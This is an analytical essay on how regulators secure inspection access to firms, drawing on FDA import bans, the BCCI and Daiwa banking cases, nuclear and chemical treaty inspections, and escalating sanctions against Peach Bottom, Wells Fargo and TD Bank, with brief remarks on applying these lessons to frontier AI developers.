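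Under section 501(j), a factory that refuses inspection can lose its US sales whether its standards are excellent or poor. This is harsh, but the company can usually end the ban by letting inspectors in, and without the rule FDA could not tell good factories from bad ones. The rule is also a bigger threat to large companies than losing a single product approval, because a refusal blocks everything the factory makes.

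### Postponed dates and missing columns

Congress required FDA to explain what counts as obstruction. The agency's guidance gives examples for each stage of an inspection, with explanations it might accept:

| Stage | Conduct that may make the drugs adulterated | Explanation FDA may accept |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Rejecting a date, postponing without a good reason or not replying | The factory runs production once a month and wants inspectors to see it |
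| Entry | Falsely denying that the factory makes drugs, or sending staff home for the day | The factory was closed for scheduled maintenance when inspectors arrived unannounced |
| Observation | Stopping production, or leaving the inspector in a conference room without documents | The inspector has not yet put on the protective clothing required in sterile areas |
| Photographs | Blocking photographs that the inspector considers necessary | Photography would damage the product |
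| Records | Withholding files, deleting columns from a spreadsheet or locking it against searches | The records need translating, or there are too many to compile at once |

Doing nothing can also count as refusing entry, for example if nobody unlocks a door, or if nobody answers the inspector's calls when people are clearly at work inside.

The NRC's lawyers settled the dispute at Point Beach by comparing inspectors' access with employees' access. FDA's test, whether the company has a reasonable explanation, covers more situations but gives the company more to argue about. The guidance isn't binding, so a court could read the statute more narrowly than FDA does. A company would probably have its best argument for refusing photography, because section 704 doesn't mention it.

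FDA used the new wording within about a year. In a July 2013 letter, it told Wockhardt, an Indian drug company, that the firm had "repeatedly delayed, denied, limited an inspection", according to *Warning Letter to Wockhardt Details Extraordinary Failures, Efforts to Deceive FDA Inspectors* by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs. RAPS later reported that when an investigator found vials with missing or incomplete labels, an analyst immediately began pouring the contents down a sink.

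In a more recent case, a Chinese maker of over-the-counter drugs lost access to the US market without an inspector having visited. According to FDA's warning letter, *Yangzhou Hongshengding Chemical Co., Ltd* (2026), the company told FDA in 2023 that it had shipped nothing to the United States for several years and had no plans to. It registered again in June 2025 and resumed shipments the next month.

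FDA asked for records on January 20, 2026, and again on February 4. The company's US agent asked for more time, and FDA gave the company until February 17, but no records arrived. The agency then sent a written request by courier, which the company received and ignored. On June 3, FDA put all the company's drugs on Import Alert 66-79. It made no finding about the drugs themselves, but wrote that it had "no indication of the level of quality assurance" behind them.

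The ban came almost 11 months after shipments resumed, so the process is not especially fast. It also rests partly on FDA's reading of the law. Section 501(j) mentions only inspections, so a company could argue that it doesn't cover ignoring a records request. FDA treats it as covering both, and RAPS's *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight* reported in November 2026 that the agency had warned two more Chinese companies for refusing records. A drafter can avoid this argument by naming records requests in the clause that sets the penalty.

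### Factories that a US warrant can't reach

When a domestic factory refuses entry, FDA can ask a judge for a warrant, and sometimes still does. A warrant gets inspectors inside, whereas section 501(j) only punishes the company for keeping them out. A warrant is therefore the better tool when inspectors need to see a production line before it is cleaned.

Section 501(j) matters most abroad. A US judge can't order a factory in India or China to admit inspectors, and prosecutors would struggle to reach a manager who stays there, but the factory's drugs have to pass through US customs before Americans can buy them. A company that refuses inspection loses only its American sales under this section, so one that sells mostly elsewhere may still prefer to refuse.

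Advance notice made FDA's right to inspect foreign drug factories less effective. Routine inspections of domestic factories are usually unannounced. Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025) reports that foreign factories used to get up to 12 weeks' notice, enough time to clean a building or rewrite its records. In May 2025 FDA announced that it would make more unannounced foreign visits, building on a pilot program in India and China.

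Figures from two FDA officials, Miller and Zeta, in *Investing in FDA’s Inspectional Enterprise*, show a large shift by August 2026:

| FDA office | Fiscal year | Inspections | Share unannounced |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2025 | 139 | 47% |
| India | 2026 to date | 76 | 87% |
| China | 2025 | 192 | 19% |
| China | 2026 to date | 114 | 61% |

The percentages make the change in India look bigger than it was. They imply about 65 unannounced inspections in fiscal 2025 and 66 in roughly the first ten months of fiscal 2026. The share rose mainly because announced inspections fell from about 74 to 10. In China, unannounced inspections roughly doubled, from about 36 to 70. Over the same ten months or so, the two offices together carried out 190 inspections in total, compared with 331 in all of fiscal 2025. An unannounced inspection is probably worth more than an announced one, but FDA was also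 visiting fewer factories.

In 2017, Congress passed a law that both strengthened and weakened FDA's inspection of medical device factories. The law extended section 501(j) to device makers, but it also required FDA to announce inspections in advance unless the agency has a specific reason to investigate.

### Drugs the country can't do without

The FDA doesn't station inspectors in drug factories, so even a cooperative factory goes unwatched most of the time. In April 2022, three inspectors arrived unannounced at a factory in Halol, India, owned by Sun Pharma, one of the largest suppliers of generic drugs to the United States. They stayed for two weeks and, according to the news organization ProPublica, found what looked like metal shavings on equipment and water leaking near areas where workers made sterile drugs. Inspectors had already reported violations there in 2018 and 2019.

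On December 7, 2022, seven months after the inspection ended, FDA (2022) told Sun that the agency could refuse all future shipments from the factory, except for 14 drugs that patients needed and that might otherwise run short. These included treatments for cancer and epilepsy. FDA recommended that an independent party check every batch of the exempted drugs, with each test done three times.

Sun's exemptions were part of a long-standing practice. ProPublica found that since 2013 FDA had exempted at least 150 drugs or ingredients from import bans on more than 20 factories, nearly all in India. Intas, another Indian company, received more than 50 exemptions when FDA barred two of its factories in 2023. Inspectors had reported that workers at one of the factories tore up testing records and poured acid on some. When FDA barred a Viatris factory in December 2024, it exempted four drugs.

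The import bans on Sun, Intas and Viatris followed manufacturing faults, not refusals to admit inspectors. But section 501(j) relies on the same threat of an import ban, and a company that makes a drug in short supply has reason to doubt that FDA will fully enforce one. Wockhardt received exemptions in 2013, the same year FDA accused it of obstructing an inspection.

Janet Woodcock, who ran FDA's drug center for most of this period, defended the exemptions as practical. She told ProPublica that without them, the agency might have had to turn to a "totally unknown manufacturer". A former official involved in the decisions argued that the extra testing made the chance of harm tiny. A patient whose cancer drug has no other supplier may well be better off with a closely checked drug from a bad factory than with none.

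The checks relied on companies that FDA had barred partly because it couldn't trust their records, and FDA didn't routinely test the exempted drugs itself. ProPublica counted more than 600 complaints about exempted drugs from the Sun factory and two Intas factories. The complaints cited about 70 hospitalizations and nine deaths. Without further study, nobody can know whether the drugs caused any of them.

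The exemptions also put little pressure on Sun to improve. ProPublica reported that when inspectors returned to Halol in June 2025, they found nearly the same problems. The FDA kept both the ban and the exemptions, which by then covered five drugs.

FDA also disclosed little about these exemptions. A 2012 law required the agency to tell Congress each year how it was relaxing its rules to prevent shortages, but ProPublica reported that FDA first mentioned the exemptions in 2024, in one footnote. The agency told reporters that it had no comprehensive list of them.

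### Approving products instead of licensing firms

A legislature that doesn't want to license companies can still secure inspections by barring the sale of products from any company that obstructs inspectors. The ban should cover everything made at the site, and the statute should define obstruction to include delay, partial records and silence. It should also let the company end the ban by admitting inspectors. A product ban can be easier to use than revoking a license because the regulator can adjust it drug by drug. At Halol, the FDA barred most of the factory's output while exempting essential drugs. The statute should require the regulator to publish each exemption with its reasons and an expiry date, and to test the exempted products itself.

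Approving products one at a time can also make a regulator dependent on a company it doesn't trust. FDA granted Sun more than 250 generic drug approvals from the late 2000s onward, while its inspectors kept reporting problems at the company's factories. ProPublica reported that no law barred the agency from refusing, but Woodcock said the agency feared lawsuits from companies rejected for past behavior. A statute could remove that fear by making a company's inspection record an explicit ground for rejecting its next product.

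Section 704 would be a weak basis for stationing an inspector permanently. It allows entry at "reasonable times" and doesn't mention an office for inspectors, so a company could argue that it permits only temporary visits. A drafter who wants resident inspectors would have to provide for them in the statute, and could then use the ban on sales to enforce their access.

A drug company eventually has to deal with FDA because it needs customers, and FDA can block its sales. A frontier AI developer could train a dangerous model and use it only inside the company, so a regulator that approves products couldn't deter it by banning sales.

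## Extending access across borders

The FDA can pressure a drug factory in India because the factory's products must pass through US customs. Banks don't ship goods, so the United States needs another way to reach a bank run from abroad. Examiners can visit its New York office often and still learn little if the important records are in a country where the examiners have no authority.

A treaty that provides for foreign inspectors binds governments, so each government has to find its own way of making companies admit them. It can make admission a condition of a company's license if the company holds a suitable one, but otherwise it may need a warrant.

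### A bank in pieces

Agha Hasan Abedi founded the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) in 1972. It grew to about $20 billion in assets, with offices in 69 countries. Herring, in *BCCI & Barings*, describes how the bank divided itself so that each country's supervisor dealt with only a part:

| Country | What BCCI had there | Why the supervisor didn't see the whole bank |
|---|---|---|
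| Luxembourg | The parent company and one of the two main banks | Luxembourg didn't supervise holding companies, and BCCI did no real banking there |
| Cayman Islands | The other main bank, with 63 branches in 28 countries | The Caymans had chartered only that bank |
| United Kingdom | The managers who ran the group, and 24 branches | The Bank of England had not chartered BCCI and didn't want to supervise it worldwide |
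| United States | Six small state-licensed offices, and several banks that BCCI controlled secretly | BCCI kept the proof of its control abroad |

BCCI also used a different auditor for each main bank, as Herring notes, until Price Waterhouse insisted in the late 1980s on auditing all of BCCI before it would approve the accounts.

International guidelines made Luxembourg responsible for supervising the whole BCCI group. Luxembourg lacked the staff and had little reason to try, since it didn't insure BCCI's deposits. It urged the Bank of England, Britain's central bank and banking supervisor, to take over, but the Bank declined. Supervisors from seven jurisdictions then formed a "college" to share what they knew, but no member took responsibility for the whole bank. The official British inquiry concluded that the Bank of England had relied on Luxembourg for too long, according to Hansard (1992),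 the record of debates in Parliament.

### Proof in another country

BCCI's US offices could not take deposits from Americans. To own an American bank that could, it needed approval from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and it had good reason to expect a refusal. So it arranged for a group of Middle Eastern investors to apply in its place to buy Financial General Bankshares, a company that owned banks in several states and later became First American.

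The Federal Reserve suspected that BCCI was behind the purchase. In *The Federal Reserve's Views on BCCI*, Corrigan, Mattingly and Taylor, three of the agency's senior officials, describe how it checked. It obtained the investors' financial statements and bank references, asked the CIA and two government departments about the investors, and held a hearing, which was unusual. The largest investor appeared in person and denied that he was a cover for anyone. The Federal Reserve approved the purchase in August 1981.

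BCCI had secretly lent the investors money to buy shares. Side agreements excused them from repaying the loans and let BCCI sell the shares and keep any profit. The share register that US examiners could see listed the investors as the owners. BCCI's most senior managers kept the side agreements outside the United States, in files that even the bank's auditors apparently could not see. Federal and state examiners inspected First American's banks for years after the purchase without finding any improper link to BCCI.

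Rumors of BCCI's ownership of First American reached the Federal Reserve in late 1988. The Federal Reserve asked supervisors in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands for help, but Luxembourg's had trouble getting information and the Cayman Islands' had no relevant records. In October 1990 the Manhattan district attorney's office passed on a tip about a confidential auditor's report. Price Waterhouse at first refused to let the Federal Reserve see the report, but that December BCCI let one official read it at the bank's London office. The report showed more than $1 billion in unpaid loans secured by shares in First American's parent company.

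*The BCCI Affair*, a Senate subcommittee's report, criticizes the Federal Reserve more than Corrigan and his colleagues did, who were defending their own agency. The subcommittee found that in 1981 the Federal Reserve had substantial circumstantial evidence of BCCI's role, and that it missed later warnings. The subcommittee also blamed the Bank of England for withholding information about the loans in the spring of 1990, which delayed a full American investigation by about eight months. That April, the Bank let BCCI move its headquarters, officers and records to Abu Dhabi, whose ruling family and government were BCCI's main shareholders. Abu Dhabi's government later withheld records and witnesses from American and British investigators.

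In June 1990 Luxembourg gave BCCI a year to leave. The bank planned to split into three parts based in different places, but none of the proposed host countries would supervise the whole bank. A year later, Price Waterhouse gave the Bank of England a draft report describing fraud on a huge scale, and on July 5, 1991, regulators in several countries closed BCCI. Forty-four countries had shut its offices by July 29.

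American regulators had already forced BCCI to shrink its official US business. Its US offices owed $252 million, but only about $17 million of that was due to outsiders. Customers in some other countries fared much worse.

### Checking the home supervisor first

The United States had let BCCI open offices with only a state's permission. In December 1991 Congress passed the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act, which required federal approval as well. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, a foreign bank now needs the Federal Reserve's approval to open a branch. Before approving, the agency must normally find that the bank's home country supervises all of its operations together, and that the bank has supplied the information needed to judge the application.

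The Federal Reserve may also consider whether the bank has given adequate assurances that it will provide information about its own and its affiliates' operations when the agency needs it to enforce US law. This provision comes closest in the Act to securing access abroad. But it is only a factor the agency "may take into account," so a drafter who considers foreign records essential should make these assurances a requirement.

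As an exception to the home-supervision test, the Federal Reserve can approve a bank if its home country is "actively working" toward full supervision and the other factors support approval. It can attach restrictions, including limits on where the office gets its money. The exception keeps the test from excluding every bank whose home country is still reforming, but it lets a bank enter before anyone is supervising all of its operations.

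The Act also gave the Federal Reserve power to close a foreign bank's state-licensed US offices. The Federal Reserve can do this if the home country does not supervise the whole bank and is not making demonstrable progress toward doing so. It can also do this if it has reasonable cause to believe that the bank broke the law or engaged in unsafe practices in the United States, and if keeping the office open would be against the public interest. It can skip the usual hearing if it needs to act quickly, but the bank can still appeal to a federal court.

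A broken promise to provide information is not a separate ground for closure. The Federal Reserve would have to treat it as a violation of law or an unsafe practice, or argue that it shows a failure of home supervision. A drafter could avoid this by listing a broken promise as its own ground for closure.

In July 1992 the world's main banking supervisors agreed on similar rules. The Basle Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) set out four:

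1. A capable home supervisor should oversee the whole bank, and should be able to block corporate structures that get in the way.
2. Both the home and the host supervisor should consent before a bank opens an office abroad.
3. Home supervisors should be able to gather information from their own banks' foreign offices.
4. A host that finds these standards unmet can impose restrictions or keep the bank out.

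Under the third standard, Luxembourg's supervisor could collect information from BCCI's office in New York, but American examiners would have no right to enter BCCI's headquarters. A host still has to rely mainly on the home supervisor for what happens abroad. If that supervisor is inadequate and isn't improving, the host should refuse the bank entry unless the host supervises the bank's local offices itself.

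It makes sense for supervisors to put most of their effort into entry. Herring points out that a supervisor has considerable discretion when a foreign bank first applies, but usually needs evidence of serious violations or insolvency to revoke a license. BCCI had entered most major markets before supervisors tightened an earlier version of the guidelines in 1983.

Critics thought the new standards could still be evaded. *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), a law review article, argued that the standards did not significantly improve regulation and would be difficult to put into practice. Supervisors did run into difficulties, and the Basle Committee's *The Supervision* (1996), a report by supervisors from large economies and offshore centers, made 29 recommendations for overcoming them.

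The American entry test at least slowed banks down. According to GAO's *Foreign Banks* (1996), a review by Congress's auditors, the Federal Reserve had received 96 applications by January 1996. It had approved 45, formally denied none, and was still considering 28. Banks had withdrawn 17, some because of concerns about supervision, and the Federal Reserve had returned six, mostly for insufficient information. The average time to approve a new office fell from 574 days to 293 after the agency revised its procedures in 1993.

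### Daiwa

Toshihide Iguchi traded US government bonds at the New York branch of Daiwa Bank, a large Japanese bank. He also ran the department that held customers' securities, so he could sell them to cover his losses and falsify the records. Over 11 years he lost about $1.1 billion.

Regulators had access to the branch and noticed its weak controls. According to the Federal Reserve's charges, the Federal Reserve and New York State criticized those controls in November 1992 and again in November 1993. Branch officials then led the regulators to believe that Iguchi no longer ran both trading and custody, and falsely notified the Federal Reserve in writing that they had separated the two. Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, later admitted that US regulators had not responded aggressively to the warning signs in 1993, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Greenspan Admits Missing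 Daiwa ‘Clues’*.

Iguchi finally confessed in a letter to Daiwa's president. Senior managers learned of the losses on July 24, 1995, and ordered staff to hide them from American authorities. FDIC chairman Helfer (1995) testified in *Daiwa Bank and the Supervision of Foreign Banks* that Japan's Ministry of Finance found out on August 8 and did not tell US regulators. Daiwa reported the losses to the Federal Reserve on September 18, eight weeks after its managers learned of them, although American rules required it to report a suspected crime within 30 days.

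The entry test probably would not have kept Daiwa out. Japan had a national banking supervisor and belonged to the Basle Committee, but the supervisor did not pass on what it knew. The ministry later conceded that it had broken the spirit of the international guidelines, which were not legally binding, and promised new procedures.

The power to close a bank's US offices worked better. On November 2, just over six weeks after Daiwa's report, federal and state regulators announced orders ending its banking business in the United States. The FDIC's *Regulators Terminate the U.S. Operations of Daiwa Bank, Ltd. Japan* (1995) shows that the orders covered offices in 11 states and gave Daiwa until February 2, 1996, to comply. The Federal Reserve acted under the 1991 Act. Because it based its case on Daiwa's own conduct, it didn't have to prove that Japanese supervision was inadequate. Daiwa agreed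 to the orders, so no court had to review them.

Federal prosecutors also charged Daiwa with crimes. Within hours, Japan's government banned the bank from opening new overseas offices and told it to scale down its foreign lending, according to The Independent's *Tokyo joins US in punishing Daiwa*.

The Daiwa case shows that a host country can carry out a threat to expel a large foreign bank. But it was an extreme case, with $1.1 billion in hidden losses and senior managers who joined in the deception. Federal supervisors took 40 formal enforcement actions against foreign banks from 1993 through 1995, and among them GAO counted only one order ending a bank's US operations, the one against Daiwa.

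The Daiwa case shows the limits of access. Examiners visited Daiwa's separate New York trust company ten times between October 1984 and January 1994 and criticized its controls every time. They did not discover that the company had lost about $97 million from trading in the 1980s, because managers had shifted the losses to affiliates in the Cayman Islands. Helfer explained that examiners rely on a bank's records and on what its officials tell them, so they are less likely to find problems that managers are hiding.

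The closure orders required Daiwa to keep its books and records in the United States so that regulators could review them. A drafter could include that duty in the license from the start, when the firm still has something to gain by complying. The license should also require the foreign parent to report serious problems directly to the host regulator. After BCCI, the Senate subcommittee went further and recommended that foreign banks be required to hold their US business in a separate American company with its own capital, and that foreign auditors be required to submit to US law if American agencies rely on their work.

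### Nuclear inspectors from Vienna

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects countries to check that they do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the United States to accept these inspections, because it recognizes the country as a nuclear-weapon state. The United States volunteered to accept them at civilian sites, partly to reassure countries that feared inspections would put their own nuclear industries at a disadvantage.

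The IAEA has no authority over an American utility, so the NRC turned the government's promise into a duty for its licensees. Part 75 of its rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers companies that hold or apply for NRC licenses, construction permits and certificates, among others. They must provide information about their nuclear material and activities, and give the IAEA access to the places where those activities occur.

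The duty takes effect in stages. The US government gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities, and the IAEA chooses from it. The NRC then notifies the company in writing and, under section 75.10, must identify which provision of the agreements applies, because some provisions lead to inspections and others mainly to reporting. The company submits a description of its facility and, under the version of section 75.21 on CustomsMobile, follows written procedures to account for its nuclear material. IAEA inspectors can then compare the company's figures with the material at the facility.

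Section 50.78 imposes the same duty on anyone who holds or applies for a reactor license or construction permit. They must supply the information when the NRC asks and let the IAEA verify it. A company that turned away an IAEA inspector would therefore risk the same penalties as one that turned away an NRC inspector.

Part 75 does not apply to facilities that the US government decides are associated with activities or information of direct national security significance, and neither the company nor the IAEA can overrule that decision. The IAEA has inspected only a few of the eligible American facilities, because its budget is limited and it has little reason to spend much of it looking for diversion in a country that already has nuclear weapons.

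A later agreement, the Additional Protocol, lets the IAEA visit more kinds of places at shorter notice to look for activities that a government has not declared. The law Congress passed in 2006 to carry out the protocol generally requires the owner's consent or an administrative warrant, rather than relying on licenses alone. For visits at two hours' notice or less, the law allows entry without consent or a warrant, but only if the Fourth Amendment permits it.

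### Canada's broader duty

Canada has no nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA inspection of all its peaceful nuclear material. Its General Nuclear Safety and Control Regulations require every licensee to take all necessary measures to help Canada comply with its safeguards agreements. Licenses for power reactors also require a safeguards program, and a document from the Canadian regulator sets out the details, such as giving IAEA inspectors access and assistance.

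Under the Canadian wording, a licensee's duty can change with Canada's international obligations, without a new clause for each type of inspection. The American rule gives companies clearer warning of what they will have to do, because the NRC notifies each one. In the United States, a duty as broad as Canada's might be harder to defend under *Burger*, which requires limits on the time, place and scope of warrantless inspections. An American drafter could combine the two approaches, with a general duty to support the treaty and a written notice that sets the limits for each site.

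Nuclear power is an unusually easy case for cross-border access because both countries rely on a domestic regulator that already licenses the company, knows the site and can punish a refusal.

### Chemical plants without a license

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also provides for international inspections of private industry. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, based in The Hague, visit factories that make products such as pesticides, plastics and medicines, because many ordinary chemicals can be used to make weapons.

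Most American chemical plants hold no federal license comparable to a reactor license. They may need environmental permits, but they don't need a federal agency's permission to be in the chemical business. Congress therefore couldn't add an inspection duty to an existing license. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, the government must first ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may withhold for any reason or none. If the owner refuses, the government has to go to a judge.

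For a routine inspection of a declared plant, the government needs an administrative warrant, as OSHA does when an employer refuses entry. The 1998 Act requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause for a *challenge inspection*, in which one country accuses another of breaking the Convention and demands access to a particular site.

The stricter standard could cause problems in the most important cases. The Convention calls for access to a challenged site within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, and the evidence needed for a warrant might come from a foreign intelligence service that doesn't want to show it to an American judge. The Convention allows a government to take account of its constitutional duties on searches when it grants access, so a judge's refusal would not necessarily put the United States in breach, but the inspectors would still be unable to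 enter. No country requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how the warrant process would work under pressure.

A company that willfully blocks an authorized inspection breaks the law. Congress originally set the civil penalty at up to $25,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. That might persuade the owner of a small plant to comply, but a large chemical company could afford the fines for some time, and it holds no license that the government could revoke.

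The Act also bars the government from requiring a company to waive its constitutional rights over these inspections to win a federal contract. Congress thus blocked a condition that could have partly made up for the lack of a license. The ban removed a source of leverage over companies that sell to the government, but it also prevented officials from using unrelated business to pressure companies into consenting.

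Other parts of the Act made the inspections easier for companies to accept. An FBI agent accompanies the international team, but employees of OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency may not. Plant managers therefore have less reason to fear that a treaty inspection will turn into a general search for safety or pollution violations, but the rule also excludes the agencies that know most about chemical plants.

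A warrant system has one advantage over license conditions because it can reach any site, including unlicensed ones. A company secretly making chemical weapons would be unlikely to apply for a license to do so. A government that relies on licenses for treaty inspections, such as those of AI developers, would also need warrants for sites whose owners had never applied for a license.

### What governments keep back

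The nuclear and chemical agreements also allow *managed access*, in which the host lets inspectors in but limits what they see. Staff might cover equipment, put away papers or log off computers. Inspectors might choose a few rooms at random instead of visiting them all. The host is supposed to offer another way to answer the inspectors' questions. Managed access can therefore protect a company's trade secrets while letting inspectors check whether it is breaking the rules.

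Managed access works best when inspectors are looking for something specific. An inspector who wants to know whether a vessel contains nerve agent may not need the recipe for the pesticide next to it. Secrets are harder to protect when they are what the inspector needs to examine. Drafters should therefore specify who decides what the company may cover and how inspectors can dispute that decision during the visit. Otherwise the company or its government can use managed access to stall until the inspectors have to leave.

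A stronger restriction in the 1998 Act lets the president refuse an inspection of any US facility if the inspection could threaten national security. The Convention has no such exception, and another government could cite the American one to keep inspectors out of its own plants. The Act also forbids sending samples from US inspections to foreign laboratories, even though inspectors may need an outside laboratory to confirm a disputed result.

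All these arrangements depend on the national government wanting the inspection to succeed. The NRC can punish a utility that shuts out the IAEA, but if it doesn't, the IAEA has no way to punish the NRC. When North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in April 2009, a legal duty on the reactor's operator to admit them would have been useless, because the government owned the reactor and had given the order. In such a case, the IAEA's board can report the country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

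## Making the threat of revocation credible

A licensed firm will admit inspectors if it expects to lose more than it gains by refusing them. That expectation depends on whether the regulator would carry out a threat to revoke the license, since it may decide after a refusal that revocation would do too much damage. A simple game can model this problem. The firm first admits or refuses the inspectors. If it refuses, the regulator either revokes the license or backs down.

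Let G be what the firm gains by keeping inspectors out, L its loss if the regulator imposes the sanction, and p the probability, in the firm's own judgment, that this will happen. The firm admits the inspectors if:

p × L > G

Suppose that hiding a fault is worth $100 million to a firm and that losing its license would cost it $10 billion. Any chance of revocation above 1 percent would then persuade the firm to give regulators access. But if the firm puts the chance at half a percent, it expects to lose only $50 million by refusing, so it will refuse. A $150 million fine that the firm considered certain would deter it better.

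Let H be the harm from carrying out the threat, including harm to the public, and let W be the harm from backing down. W includes losing the ability to observe what this firm does and teaching other firms that they can refuse too. The regulator will carry out the threat if H is smaller than W. If the firm can see that H is larger, p falls to zero and the size of L no longer matters.

When the public depends on a firm, the firm's loss from revocation and the harm to others rise together. Revoking a gun dealer's license hurts the dealer and few other people. Revoking the license of a utility that supplies a whole city would ruin the company and cut off customers who did nothing wrong. The utility therefore has less reason to expect revocation, even though it has more to lose.

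A drafter can reduce the harm revocation would do to customers by arranging for someone else to serve them, as Congress did for reactors. Announcing in advance what will follow a refusal gives the regulator more to lose by backing down, because it would have to do so in public. The drafter can also add milder sanctions that do little harm to anyone but the firm.

### The sanctions pyramid

In 1992 Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed arranging sanctions as a pyramid, an idea that many regulators have since adopted. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black 2008) describes the regulator as starting at the base with persuasion and, if the firm doesn't cooperate, moving up through warnings, civil penalties and criminal penalties to suspension of the license and finally revocation. The regulator moves back down when the firm complies. Most disputes should end near the base, because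 both sides know the regulator can move up to harsher sanctions.

Baldwin and Black object that the top sanction, such as revoking a major utility's license, may be so severe that the regulator can never use it. An agency may also lack the evidence to escalate or fear the political consequences. If firms see that a regulator never goes beyond the same sanction for years, they will learn to ignore the more severe ones.

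This is a strong objection to relying on revocation, but a weaker one to the pyramid as a whole. The firm only has to believe that the regulator would take some step that costs it more than G, even if that step falls short of revocation, which is why the middle of the pyramid matters most.

Baldwin and Black also point out that gradual escalation may be unsuitable for catastrophic risks. A regulator shut out of a place where a disaster could start shouldn't have to send two warning letters before imposing a heavier penalty. They also report the legal scholar Karen Yeung's complaint that the pyramid punishes firms for failing to cooperate, whether or not they did serious harm. This complaint is weaker when the license requires the firm to give regulators access, because a firm that refuses has broken a duty to cooperate. Even then, similar refusals should bring similar penalties.

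### Two years without power at Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom nuclear plant case began with an anonymous tip from a worker (Los Angeles Times, 1991). On March 24, 1987, the NRC received information that control room operators there were sleeping on duty, and a week later it ordered Unit 3 to shut down within 36 hours. Unit 2 was already down for refueling (NRC, *Information Notice No. 87-21*, 1987), so the order initially took only one working reactor out of service, which made H lower than it might have been.

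The NRC had already tried fines. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* counted eight notices of violation at the plant between 1970 and 1987, and $485,000 in penalties. These included a $200,000 penalty in June 1986 for a control rod error and another penalty in February 1987, seven weeks before the shutdown, over the dismissal of an employee who had engaged in legally protected activities. Those penalties were for other violations, and the NRC went almost straight to the top of the pyramid over the sleeping operators because it considered continued operation "an immediate threat to the public health and safety" (order quoted in Lochbaum 2018, *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*).

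Philadelphia Electric, the plant's operator, kept its licenses but could not run the reactors. The NRC's commissioners voted 3 to 0 in April 1989 to lift the shutdown order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. Unit 2 stayed shut until that May and Unit 3 until December, more than two and a half years after the order. GAO found that the NRC had no criteria for what either side should do after a shutdown. Drafters could shorten future shutdowns by stating in the rule what a firm must do to reopen.

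The agency also proposed a record $1.25 million fine against the company and fines of $500 to $1,000 against 33 operators. The Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reported that the agency had never before proposed to fine individual operators.

To get its reactors running again, the company reshuffled its management, introduced a new shift rotation and chose less comfortable chairs. It also found that its maintenance backlog was larger than it had thought, and had reduced it significantly by March 1989.

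In 2007 videos showed security guards asleep at the same plant. The guards worked for a contractor, and twenty years had passed, so their conduct is weak evidence of whether the shutdown had reformed the operators. The NRC responded much more mildly this time, issuing a White finding, the second-lowest grade, and leaving both reactors running. Lochbaum argued that the agency could not have been right both times. Sleeping guards are arguably less dangerous than sleeping operators, which may justify some of the difference, but a plant owner that compared the two cases had reason to lower its estimate of p.

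### Limits on growth at Wells Fargo and TD Bank

American regulators have generally looked for ways to punish large banks without revoking their charters. Daiwa lost its US business in 1996, but it was a foreign bank with a home country to return to. Hsu (2023), in *Detecting, Preventing, and Addressing Too Big To Manage*, described how the OCC, which he then led, escalated against large banks:

1. Examiners privately tell the bank what to fix.
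2. The agency issues a public order, sometimes with a fine.
3. It restricts the bank's growth or activities.
4. It makes the bank sell businesses.

Charter revocation wasn't on the list. Hsu added growth limits because a bank that keeps failing to fix a problem after a fine can seem to regard the fine as a "cost of doing business". He thought the fourth step was practical because the largest US banks must already identify businesses they could sell quickly and prepare them for sale. That preparation lowers H before any dispute begins.

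The Federal Reserve imposed the best-known growth limit in February 2018. After scandals that included fake customer accounts, it barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The bank had to improve its governance and risk management and pass an outside review. It also had to replace three board members, according to Independent Banker's *Fed lifts growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025).

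The cap lasted more than seven years, until June 3, 2025. Meanwhile, other large US banks increased their assets by 18.5 to 141.8 percent, according to *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*. If Wells Fargo had grown only as fast as the slowest of them, it would have added about $360 billion. Customers kept their accounts throughout, although some would-be borrowers may have had to go elsewhere.

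There is fairly good evidence that the bank changed. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of its 2018 action in March, after two outside reviews, and said the work had "spanned nearly a decade". Wells Fargo then had no public consent order for the first time in at least 15 years, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026). Critics, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, had said the cap was lifted too soon. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, credited the bank's management and board as well as strict supervision, so the cap probably wasn't the only cause of the change.

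TD Bank, a large Canadian bank, was the second to face such a cap. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to felony charges over money laundering and agreed to pay more than $3 billion. Its two US banks kept their charters, but the OCC limited their combined assets to $434 billion, the total on September 30 of that year, and required them to get permission before opening branches or offering new products (Fortune, 2024). The cap stays until the banks have met the order's requirements, though the OCC can suspend it temporarily in unusual circumstances.

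It is too early to judge the result. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026) reported on December 3 that TD had spent $561 million this year fixing its US controls and expected to complete management's part of the work in 2027. The cap has not ruined the business. *For TD Bank, US is source of both profits and headaches* (Place, 2026) reported that US profits were growing rapidly, and TD plans to open 100 new US branches if regulators agree.

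The TD cap made Hsu's warning more believable, but the OCC has since weakened it. In 2023 the agency added an appendix to its enforcement manual under which banks with persistent weaknesses could face growth limits, forced sales and exit from whole markets. OCC (2026) announced in August that it had deleted the appendix. The agency kept escalation as a principle and may still take any lawful action at any time, but its staff should now use the least intervention reasonably necessary. The deletion fits the agencies' wider shift in focus toward material financial risks, but it gives a bank less reason to expect the most severe actions.

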